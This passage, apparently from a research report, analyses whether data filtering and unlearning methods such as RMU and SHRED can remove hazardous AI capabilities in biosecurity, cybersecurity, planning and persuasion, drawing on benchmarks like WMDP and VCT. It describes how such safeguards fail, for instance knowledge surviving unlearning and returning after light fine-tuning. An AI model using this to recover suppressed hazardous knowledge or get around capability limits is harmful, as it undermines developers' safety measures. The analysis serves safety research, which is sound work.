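The arithmetic gives a slightly lower figure, since one fifth of 46.1 percent is 9.2 percent. A sample of five is also very small. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed proportion, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With one real match in a sample of five, the interval runs from about 4 to 62 percent. Multiplying these bounds by the 46.1 percent of questions with a matching word gives a coverage of 2 to 29 percent of all the cybersecurity questions.

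That range still depends on the sample being random, but Hu and colleagues took the first five matches they found. These were questions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and neighbouring questions may resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the test.

Coverage could be higher than the 46.1 percent that Hu and colleagues call an upper bound, because the search could miss documents that teach an answer. It ignored words shorter than seven characters, which would exclude many commands and abbreviations, and it couldn't match answers phrased differently. If the forget set covered one in ten of the unmatched questions, total coverage would rise by about 5 percentage points.

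They find some support for their estimate in SHRED's own results. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the method lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points. Zephyr answers 44 percent of these questions correctly, 19 points better than guessing. If the forget set covered 10 to 15 percent of the questions, and Zephyr was about as accurate on those as on the rest, reducing it to guessing on them would lower its overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A drop of 5 points would correspond to coverage of about a quarter. This result also suggests low coverage, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a tenth from a quarter, especially since an update may damage answers that the forget set doesn't cover.

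The 92.9 percent for biology is even harder to interpret, because Hu and colleagues did not read any of those matches. Many are probably real, since the forget set includes papers the questions were based on. But it also has about 25 times as many documents as the cybersecurity set, which gives it many more chances to contain a word by accident. Running the same search on the wrong answers would give a useful baseline. If their words turned up nearly as often, the matches would be weak evidence of coverage.

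### Skills that no listed document teaches

The last question in the table shows a problem that better searching wouldn't solve. It contains a C program that repeatedly scrambles the binary digits of several stored values and combines them into a checksum. The four answer choices are all 16-digit codes in the same format, so a model has to work through the program step by step to find the right one.

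A model can answer correctly even if no training document contains the answer. Source code, programming lessons and binary arithmetic can teach it to trace a program, and almost none of that material is about hacking, so leaving 1,000 hacking documents out of training would hardly reduce it. In the terms used earlier, this part of the skill has diffuse dependence, or at best dependence confined to a topic as broad as programming.

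The question about the macro also gives the model some code to interpret, and such questions seem to be common in the test. It has 300 questions on reviewing functions in source code, 298 on dissecting network packets and 283 on reviewing assembly, a low-level programming language. These make up 44 percent of the cybersecurity questions. Some may mostly require recall, such as knowing what a field in a packet means, so 44 percent is only a rough estimate of the procedural share. The biology questions mainly test knowledge, though Li and colleagues say they include some of the know-how needed to troubleshoot experiments.

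Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had to remove the skill questions from WMDP before using it to test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. Their test applies unlearning to a set of facts, trains the model again on some of them, and checks whether it can now state the others. This works only if learning some of the facts doesn't help the model guess the rest. Skill questions don't meet this condition, because a model that practised reading code on some questions would get better at reading code in others, whether or not it had kept anything from before the unlearning.

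Deeb and Roger's filtered version of WMDP, WMDP-Deduped, has 785 questions. That number doesn't show how much of WMDP is factual, because they also removed questions that relied on the same information as others. But their reason for filtering matches what Ruis and colleagues found with influence scores, where two slope questions drew on many of the same documents and two factual questions did not. Deeb and Roger add that their method can't test whether a model has unlearned a capability such as coding, because it would be hard to build two groups of examples that don't help with each other.

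### Even a song has many sources

Listing the documents behind a skill is hard partly because nobody knows exactly what to search for. Song lyrics should be much easier to find, since the target is a fixed sequence of words. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested this easier case in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* with CLEANSLATE, a benchmark of 4,616 American hit songs and 50 books. The task is to stop a model from reciting a given work while preserving its knowledge of facts about the work and its ability to recite others.

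The first step was to measure how widely each work's words are spread through training text. In one training mixture, exact matches of at least five consecutive words covered 94.2 percent of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and matches of at least 25 words covered 56.4 percent. The matching passages came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics sites, the song's words appear in a file of Python code, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A search for official copies would miss most of these documents. The song is not unusual, since the median work in the benchmark matched 119 documents.

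Those counts measure shared wording, and Jha and colleagues caution that the counts don't prove that any document caused a model to recite the song. Some five-word matches will be coincidences or common phrases. About a fifth of the words in The Weeknd's "Red Terror" appear in matches of at least seven words in a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A model may also complete lyrics that weren't in its training data. Llama 3.1 gives high probabilities to parts of The Weeknd's "Drive", which came out after the model did. The song's chorus is so repetitive that the prompt already contains nearly the same words as the continuation.

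Jha and colleagues then tested whether a search could produce a useful forget set. For each of six models, they chose up to 50 works that the model could partly recite. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to the exact next 100 characters. They used three search methods, each of which produced a forget set from training text that overlapped with the works. They then updated the models with SimNPO, an unlearning method that makes the text in the forget set less probable.

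On average, the number of extractable target passages fell by only 20.5 to 21.6 percent, depending on the search method. Extractable passages from works that nobody had asked to suppress fell more, by 23.4 to 26.2 percent. The searches therefore failed to produce a selective update even for text whose exact wording was known.

The figure of about a fifth depends heavily on the unlearning method, so it is not a reliable estimate of how much of the relevant text the searches found. Jha and colleagues tried two other methods on three of the models, using the same forget sets. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, disrupts a model's internal activity on the forget set. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own earlier predictions, but with the memorised words made less likely. The table gives averages across those three models for two forget sets, one from a keyword search of web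 text and one made from the target works themselves.

| Forget set | Unlearning method | Fall in target passages | Fall in other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Target works | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% |
| Target works | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Target works | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% |

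With UNDIAL, the forget set that had barely worked under SimNPO suppressed almost everything, so the success of an update is a poor measure of how complete its forget set is. The sets made from the target works were about three to four times larger than those from the keyword search and therefore led to more training steps. Their better results with SimNPO may not come only from better content.

Even when the forget set contained exactly the right passages, SimNPO and UNDIAL left models unable to recite most of the songs and books they were supposed to keep. The examples of text to preserve all came from Wikipedia, so none of them trained the models to keep reciting other lyrics. The models had apparently learned to stop reciting in general, instead of only the 50 targeted works.

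### A few examples can drive an update

If an update can generalise this far beyond its examples, it may not need many of them. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* by running unlearning on Zephyr-7B with random parts of the WMDP forget sets. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole. Their results with RMU follow; guessing would score 25 percent.

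| Share of the forget set used | Biology accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 44.5% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 28.0% | 26.7% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 27.6% | 26.0% |
| All | 30.5% | 26.4% |

A twentieth of the documents worked as well as all of them, with little further loss on a broad test of general knowledge. The small sets needed more passes. With 1 percent of the biology set, the update took more than 70 passes to match the usual single pass through the whole set, a broadly similar amount of training. More sophisticated methods of choosing the documents did little better than choosing at random.

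Pal and colleagues then cut the text much further, using OpenAI's o1 model to pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity and deleting everything else. Running the update on the remaining strings of keywords produced most of the effect of the full documents, even though the strings contain no complete sentences and state no facts.

The text in a forget set doesn't even need to have existed when the model was trained. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) studies synthetic forget sets, which are written by a language model. One of the sets it compares consists of 20,000 examples that GPT-4o-mini generated from the single keyword "biosecurity", and another was generated the same way from "cybersecurity".

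Results on a benchmark called RWKU show how such an update can work. RWKU tests whether models can forget 200 famous people. It supplies no forget set, and Jha and colleagues explain that it builds one from text written by the model under test. Hu and colleagues applied SHRED using 4,000 biographies of these people. A score for how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones fell from 80.1 to 27.7, and a combined score for general abilities fell from 63.5 to 56.5. Biographies that a model writes from memory can't be the documents it learned about those people from.

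### Why that does not make the sources few

Someone might argue that if 5 percent of a forget set is enough to eliminate an ability, the ability must depend on a small number of documents. The way RMU works shows why this doesn't follow. For each token t in the forget set, it reduces

$$\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where h(t) is the model's internal activity at a chosen layer, u is a random direction fixed before the update begins, and c is a number that sets how far to push. A second term keeps the activity on ordinary Wikipedia text close to what it was. The target, c times u, is the same for a paper on influenza as for one on anthrax. The update therefore doesn't work out what each document taught the model and reverse it. The model learns to recognise a kind of text and to disrupt its own processing whenever that kind of text appears. The number of examples it needs depends on how hard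 the subject is to distinguish from Wikipedia, however many documents taught the model about it.

Pal and colleagues' random draws fit this explanation. In five trials on biology, the standard deviation of the results was under 2 percentage points, even though two random samples of 5 percent share, on average, only one in twenty of their documents. If the update depended on including the few documents behind the ability, most samples would miss them and results would vary widely.

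Cybersecurity is an even clearer case. Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget set covers 10 to 15 percent of the test questions, yet RMU lowers accuracy on the whole test almost to chance. RMU must therefore have disrupted many answers that the set doesn't cover, as Hu and colleagues also conclude. Li and colleagues found similar damage in neighbouring subjects. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent on a standard virology test and from 65 to 45 percent on a computer security test, though neither test was a target.

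Deeb and Roger's test shows that the forgotten facts were mostly still in the weights. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Where unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge, the retrained model regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Guessing explains only part of this. If the original scored 60 percent, a model that knew nothing would regain 42 percent of that accuracy by guessing, far less than 88 percent. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so retraining could not have restored what the source documents contributed if unlearning had removed it.

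Small forget sets may also suppress hazardous knowledge less strongly. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on 600 examples of unrelated material, such as school mathematics, and some of the hazardous knowledge returned. In some tests, it returned faster and more fully in models unlearned with a small part of the forget set than in models unlearned with the whole set.

To find out how many documents the ability depends on, a developer would have to leave that 5 percent out of pretraining instead of using it in an update. The model would still train on the other 95 percent, which covers the same topics, and on everything else in the corpus about viruses or hacking.

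## Which hazardous skills are concentrated enough for a forget set to capture?

Leaving a set of documents out of training removes a skill only if the remaining documents don't teach it. Some hazardous skills consist largely of facts that appear almost only in specialist writing. Others are ordinary skills put to a harmful use, and leaving out every harmful document would remove very little of them because harmless documents teach them too.

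Serious misuse would usually require a mixture of facts and skills. Someone might need a model to supply a technical fact, diagnose a failed experiment, find a flaw in software, make a plan that stays coherent over weeks, or write a convincing lie. The evidence on how these abilities depend on training data is fairly good for facts and thin for planning and lying.

### Specific technical facts

Facts that nobody could deduce are the best candidates for a forget set, since a model can only get them from text. The strongest evidence that removal works on real documents is O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, which cut recall to about the level of guessing.

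In a cleaner case, Hu and colleagues applied SHRED, their unlearning method, to the invented biographies that Wei and colleagues had inserted into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Before the update, the model's continuations of the biographies had a perfect score of 1.000 for overlap with the true text. Afterward they scored 0.113, close to the 0.119 scored by a model trained without the biographies. Accuracy on a broad exam stayed at about 51 percent.

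This is close to the ideal result, but the score measures only wording. Deeb and Roger found that other unlearning methods left most facts in the weights, and that may also be true here even if the score matches that of a model that never read the text.

SHRED's design also suggests which parts of a document a forget set can capture. In each document, the method picks the tokens that the model found hardest to predict, makes them less likely, and leaves the model's other predictions alone. The hard tokens tend to be names, dates and technical terms, while the easy ones are words the model would have learned from the rest of the corpus anyway. In a brewing manual, the update would presumably target particular yeasts and temperatures but not the usual order of steps.

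Facts can also be inferred from other facts. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Anyone who knows the tower is in Paris can recover the forgotten fact from that statement. A hazardous fact that can be inferred from many others needs a wider forget set, which removes more harmless knowledge.

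That loss is easy to underestimate. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to measure the harmless biology knowledge they wanted to keep, but left out virology and medical genetics because both overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Good scores on the remaining subjects are therefore weak evidence of what a vaccine researcher would lose.

### Laboratory troubleshooting

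The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and CAIS, measures practical knowledge, such as why an experiment with a virus failed. People can lack this knowledge even if they know a great deal about the virus. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, better than 94 percent of the experts.

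The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives newer results for open models on the 107 questions in the 2026 version that don't need an image. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every true one and no false ones. Choosing at random would succeed about 7 percent of the time with four statements and almost never with ten, so guessing helps much less than it does on WMDP. Experts scored 21.1 percent. The best of the 13 models, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, and Beam scored 52 percent.

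The models had no search tools, so any knowledge they used was in their weights. But the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and consists of written problems, so a high score doesn't show that a model could guide a novice through an experiment.

The experts missed most of the answers even with access to the web, so the know-how may rarely appear in writing, or may appear where a search doesn't find it, such as a remark in a paper about something else. A developer searching for documents to remove would have the same trouble. The models nevertheless learned enough to double the experts' score. A broad subject filter could remove the skill if the models absorbed it from many scattered remarks about virology, but would leave much of it intact if they combined general biology with a general method of diagnosing faults.

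Each explanation has some evidence behind it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model built for programming scored roughly as well as the human experts on VCT, which suggests that the skill doesn't require a special emphasis on virology. But the model's training data may have included a lot of biology.

Results for Beam and another open model, Kimi K3, suggest the opposite. Kimi K3 scored 59.3 percent on a test of general molecular biology and Beam scored 48.5 percent, but Beam did slightly better on VCT, with 52 percent to Kimi K3's 50.5. General laboratory knowledge apparently doesn't determine skill in virology. But with 107 questions, a gap of several points can arise by chance.

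Troubleshooting scores also depend on the question format. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that every model compared beat the average human baseline of 40 percent on a SecureBio set of 350 virology questions. In a second test, the models were given common published protocols with serious errors added, along with a description of the failed result, and had to write a correction in their own words. All of them scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. The first test, which involves choosing true statements, may depend more on stored facts, while writing a correction also requires a method. But the second test used common protocols, which scientists know well, so their familiarity may also explain why the models scored below them.

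Retraining would be much better evidence, but models as weak as O'Brien and colleagues' would probably score so low on VCT that filtering could make little visible difference. Training two larger models, one with virology documents and one without, could show how much of the skill depends on those documents.

### A failed beer fermentation

Brewing shows why it matters whether a skill consists of facts, a method or both. Suppose a home brewer's beer has stopped fermenting with too much sugar left in it. To find the cause, a model needs facts about what temperatures the yeast tolerates, how much alcohol it can survive, how much sugar it normally leaves, and how long fermentation normally takes. It also needs a general method of comparing what happened with what should have happened and ruling out causes one at a time.

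If the model needs all of these, and success at each is independent of the others, its probability of a correct diagnosis is

$$P = m \times r^4$$

where m is the probability that the method works and r is the probability of recalling each fact.

| Situation | Each fact (r) | Method (m) | Correct diagnosis (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Facts mostly removed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
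| Facts looked up | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Removing most of the model's recall of the facts cuts its success rate from about one in two to less than one in a hundred, even though the method is untouched. To get the same drop by weakening only the method, a developer would have to reduce the method's success rate from 0.8 to 0.01, and the model would then presumably fail to diagnose faulty cars and computers too. But a model that can look the facts up does better than the original did, so removing facts can block a mixed skill only while the model cannot look them up or work them out.

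The independence assumption may overstate the effect of removal. If all four facts come from the same few brewing guides, a model that has learned one has probably learned the others. In the extreme case, the model knows all four with probability 0.3 and none otherwise, so its probability of success after removal is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, almost forty times the figure in the table. Hazardous facts from the same specialist papers could be correlated in this way.

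O'Brien and colleagues note that a model probably adds little when harmful information is easy to search for, because a person could find it without the model. This is true of a brewer who already knows how to diagnose faults, but a novice who looks up all four facts still lacks the method, which the model can supply. The virologists scored low on the VCT despite having internet access, which suggests that searching often isn't enough for laboratory work.

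### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Cyber skills are the hardest to classify because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A security flaw is usually a mistake in normal code, and a programmer fixing it must understand the same code as an attacker. WMDP's cybersecurity forget set covers only an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the benchmark's cybersecurity questions. Later evidence from developers suggests that even a much fuller set would miss much of the skill.

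*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general-purpose Anthropic model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model can't have recalled these flaws from its training data, because nobody had written about them, but it may still have depended on security writing about similar flaws.

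Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

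Outside testing supports the claim that Mythos Preview's cyber skills made a real advance, but doesn't show what caused it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on security puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, say OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, the skill doesn't depend on training data that only Anthropic has.

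Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, comes closer to a removal experiment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, but that its cyber skill improved substantially anyway as it became more capable in general. Quartz (2026) gives figures from one of Anthropic's tests, which asks models to find flaws in open-source software and then exploit them:

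| Model | Flaws found | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 |

The two models were almost equal at finding flaws but differed greatly in turning them into attacks. The exploit counts are small, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also places it substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations.

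Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without explicit training, so the lack of cyber tasks isn't enough to explain why Opus 5 is weak at writing them. Opus 5 may be less capable at long, exacting work. Exploitation would be a better target for a forget set than finding flaws if it needs specialist training that a developer could withhold, and finding flaws comes with general programming ability.

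These results also come from leaving cyber practice tasks out of training, which is different from removing security manuals and accounts of past attacks from the pretraining corpus, so they can't show how well a model would do if it had never read about security. Anthropic also didn't train matched versions of Opus 5 with and without the tasks. It says of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, that any cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities", which is a reasonable interpretation but not a measurement.

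Developers have tried to separate the two kinds of skill in training. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. That model was less advanced at security than Mythos Preview, but we can't tell from this comparison whether those efforts were the reason.

A forget set could probably capture details of particular attack tools, past attacks and widely documented flaws. Removing enough general programming text to prevent a model from analysing code would also ruin its ability to program. Anthropic instead sets limits when people use the model, with classifiers that let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but block it from creating exploits.

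### Planning over many steps

The training that teaches a model to plan may not consist of documents. Developers improve planning partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. Performance across its tests kept rising with more of this training, with no sign of levelling off. The tests cover coding, reasoning and tool use, so the result isn't specific to planning.

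A pretraining filter can't remove what a model learns by practising. In principle, a developer could also leave hazardous tasks out of the practice set, but Opus 5's improvement on cyber tasks without training on them suggests that this has limited effect. Planning an attack and planning the repair of a large program both require a model to keep track of a goal, check intermediate results and change its plan after a failure.

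Written accounts of past attacks might teach a model which steps such an attack needs. Those accounts could go into a forget set, though this would make the model less useful to historians and security analysts, and the ability to carry out a long plan would probably remain. This limits what filtering can achieve in biology too. Anthropic expects the most substantial biology-related risks to come from long-running, autonomous research, where it says Opus 5 still has important limitations. If such a model mainly lacks planning ability, better planning could add to the risk even if a forget set has removed many facts.

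### Persuasion and deception

Almost any collection of human writing contains examples of persuasion and deception. Advertisements, sermons, novels and court transcripts all show how people do it. A forget set could contain scam scripts or propaganda manuals, but a model could still learn the techniques from the rest of the corpus.

The closest evidence is O'Brien and colleagues' tentative distinction between knowledge and tendencies, which fits persuasion only loosely. Willingness to deceive is a tendency, but skill at deceiving also requires understanding what another person believes.

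In a test reported in the Opus 5 system card, even a version of the model without safeguards remained well below the level needed to run a harmful influence campaign by itself. This is evidence about what the model could do, but it doesn't show where the ability comes from. A model may fail such a test because it can't manage a long operation, even if each of its messages is persuasive.

A model that couldn't represent deception would struggle with many harmless tasks, such as writing a detective story, warning someone about a fraudulent email or preparing a lawyer for a hostile witness. It might also be worse at recognising when its own users are trying to manipulate it. Personal details about a particular target are an exception because they are facts and may appear in few documents.

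### How the skills compare

The table separates what researchers and developers have measured from what that evidence only suggests. The last column is a judgement about the inference, not a statistical confidence level.

| Skill | Measured | Inferred | What a forget set could capture | Harmless ability lost with it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific technical facts | Filtering biology text cut recall to about chance in 6.9-billion-parameter models | Documents on the subject supply most of the facts, though not always a short list | Much of it, if the list is nearly complete | Medical and scientific knowledge close to the hazard | Fairly high |
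| Laboratory troubleshooting | Leading models outscore virologists on VCT without search tools | The skill mixes specialist facts with a general method | The specialist facts | Help with vaccines, diagnosis and ordinary virology | Moderate |
| Finding software flaws | Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 without training on cyber tasks | Most of the skill comes from general programming | Details of known flaws and tools | Code review and repair | Fairly high |
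| Exploiting software flaws | Opus 5 was far behind Mythos 5 | Some specialist training may help, but general ability can be enough | Accounts of past attacks and techniques | Security testing by defenders | Low |
| Planning over many steps | Beam improved across its tests with more reinforcement learning | Practice on many kinds of task supports it | Accounts of particular plans | Most long, independent work | Moderate |
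| Persuasion or deception | No direct measurement of dependence | Support is spread through ordinary writing | Scripts and personal details | Fiction, negotiation and fraud detection | Low to moderate |

### Tests for placing a new skill

If a skill isn't in the table, a developer could run cheap tests before paying to train a filtered model. No single test is decisive, because each can give the same result for two kinds of dependence.

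The developer repeats Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of accuracy with document frequency, using questions that need the skill. A steep rise in accuracy with the number of relevant documents suggests that stored facts limit performance. If a model diagnoses fermentation problems as well with rare yeasts as with common ones, it probably relies mostly on a general method. When a question needs several facts, the document count for the rarest may matter most, because missing one fact can make the answer wrong.

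To test for shared influence across questions, the developer correlates their influence scores, as Ruis and colleagues did for slopes and facts. In virology, the developer might compare questions about two failed experiments with different viruses, using control questions that have the same layout but no fault to diagnose. High correlations would suggest a shared method or shared subject matter. Low correlations could mean that the questions share neither, or could result from noise.

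To measure the gap between closed-book and open-book performance, the developer asks each question twice, once without sources and once with a passage that contains the relevant facts. In the brewing example, the gap is 0.8 − 0.52, or 0.28, for the ordinary model and about 0.79 for the model without the facts. A model that fails even with the passage probably lacks the method. O'Brien and colleagues' abstracts made the questions trivial. To avoid this in a test of troubleshooting, the passage should give the yeast's temperature range but not the cause of the failure.

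Letting the model search for its own sources is more realistic but harder to control. When OpenAI ran its virology questions with web browsing, it blocked a list of sites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and reviewed every flagged case by hand. Without these checks, a high open-book score might only mean that the model had found the answer key.

Deeb and Roger's retraining test can also help to classify a skill. If the skill consists of separate facts, retraining a model on some of them should not restore the rest. But Maiwald and colleagues found that training on proteins from the removed virus families restored performance on other, held-out proteins, so learning one protein evidently helps with another.

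After unlearning, a model may instead regain items that were still in its weights. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by applying the same training to a model that never saw the subject. If both models improve, training on some items helps a model learn the others. If only the unlearned model improves, unlearning suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

A skill is a good candidate for a forget set if accuracy rises with how often the relevant material appears in training, different questions share few influential documents, open-book accuracy is much higher than closed-book accuracy, and relearning some items doesn't restore the others. Even then, there may be too many documents to collect, or they may be too hard to recognise. In cybersecurity, some questions about particular tools might pass all four tests, but the ability to find unknown flaws would not, so a developer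 should test the parts of a skill separately.

### Does stronger reasoning make fact removal less useful?

Good reasoning and planning may help a model make up for removed facts. A model that reasons well may be able to infer a missing detail from related facts, as with Paris and the Eiffel Tower. Reasoning also helps models recall facts they have stored but can't state immediately, which makes incomplete removal less effective. Models that plan well are also better at searching, checking sources and noticing which fact they lack.

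However, filtering did more damage to Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones. On a test of predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch, filtering lowered scores by 1.58 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.80 points at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford also found it for medical text.

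Making a protein model larger doesn't show what a much better reasoner could do without the facts, however, because protein models don't work through problems in steps. The results do suggest that some missing knowledge is easier to replace. Filtering did less harm to predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's stability than to predictions of how they affect the virus's fitness. Proteins from other organisms may teach a model more about stability than about viral fitness.

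The fermentation example can illustrate both arguments. Suppose better reasoning improves only the method, from 0.8 to 0.95. The ordinary model's success rises from 0.52 to 0.62, but the model without the facts stays below 0.01. Removing the facts therefore prevents a slightly larger number of successful diagnoses than before.

Now suppose reasoning instead lets the model work out a fact it can't recall, with probability w. The chance of having each fact becomes

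$$r + (1-r)w$$

and P uses this value in place of r. With the method back at 0.8, the results are:

| Chance of working out a missing fact (w) | Ordinary model | Facts mostly removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Removing facts still protects well when a model can work out half of the missing ones, since it fails six times out of seven. But a model that can work out nine in ten does better without the facts than the original model did with them. The protection can therefore weaken quickly once reasoning reaches a certain level, and tests on weaker models may give little warning.

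How high w can go depends on the kind of fact. A model can't work out an arbitrary name or an unpublished measurement by reasoning, but it might calculate a reaction's energy or infer a program's behaviour from its code. Fact removal should therefore last longest for hazards that depend on arbitrary details, especially if those details are hard to find online. It is weakest for cyber skill, where the model can often learn what it needs by reading and running the program it is working on.
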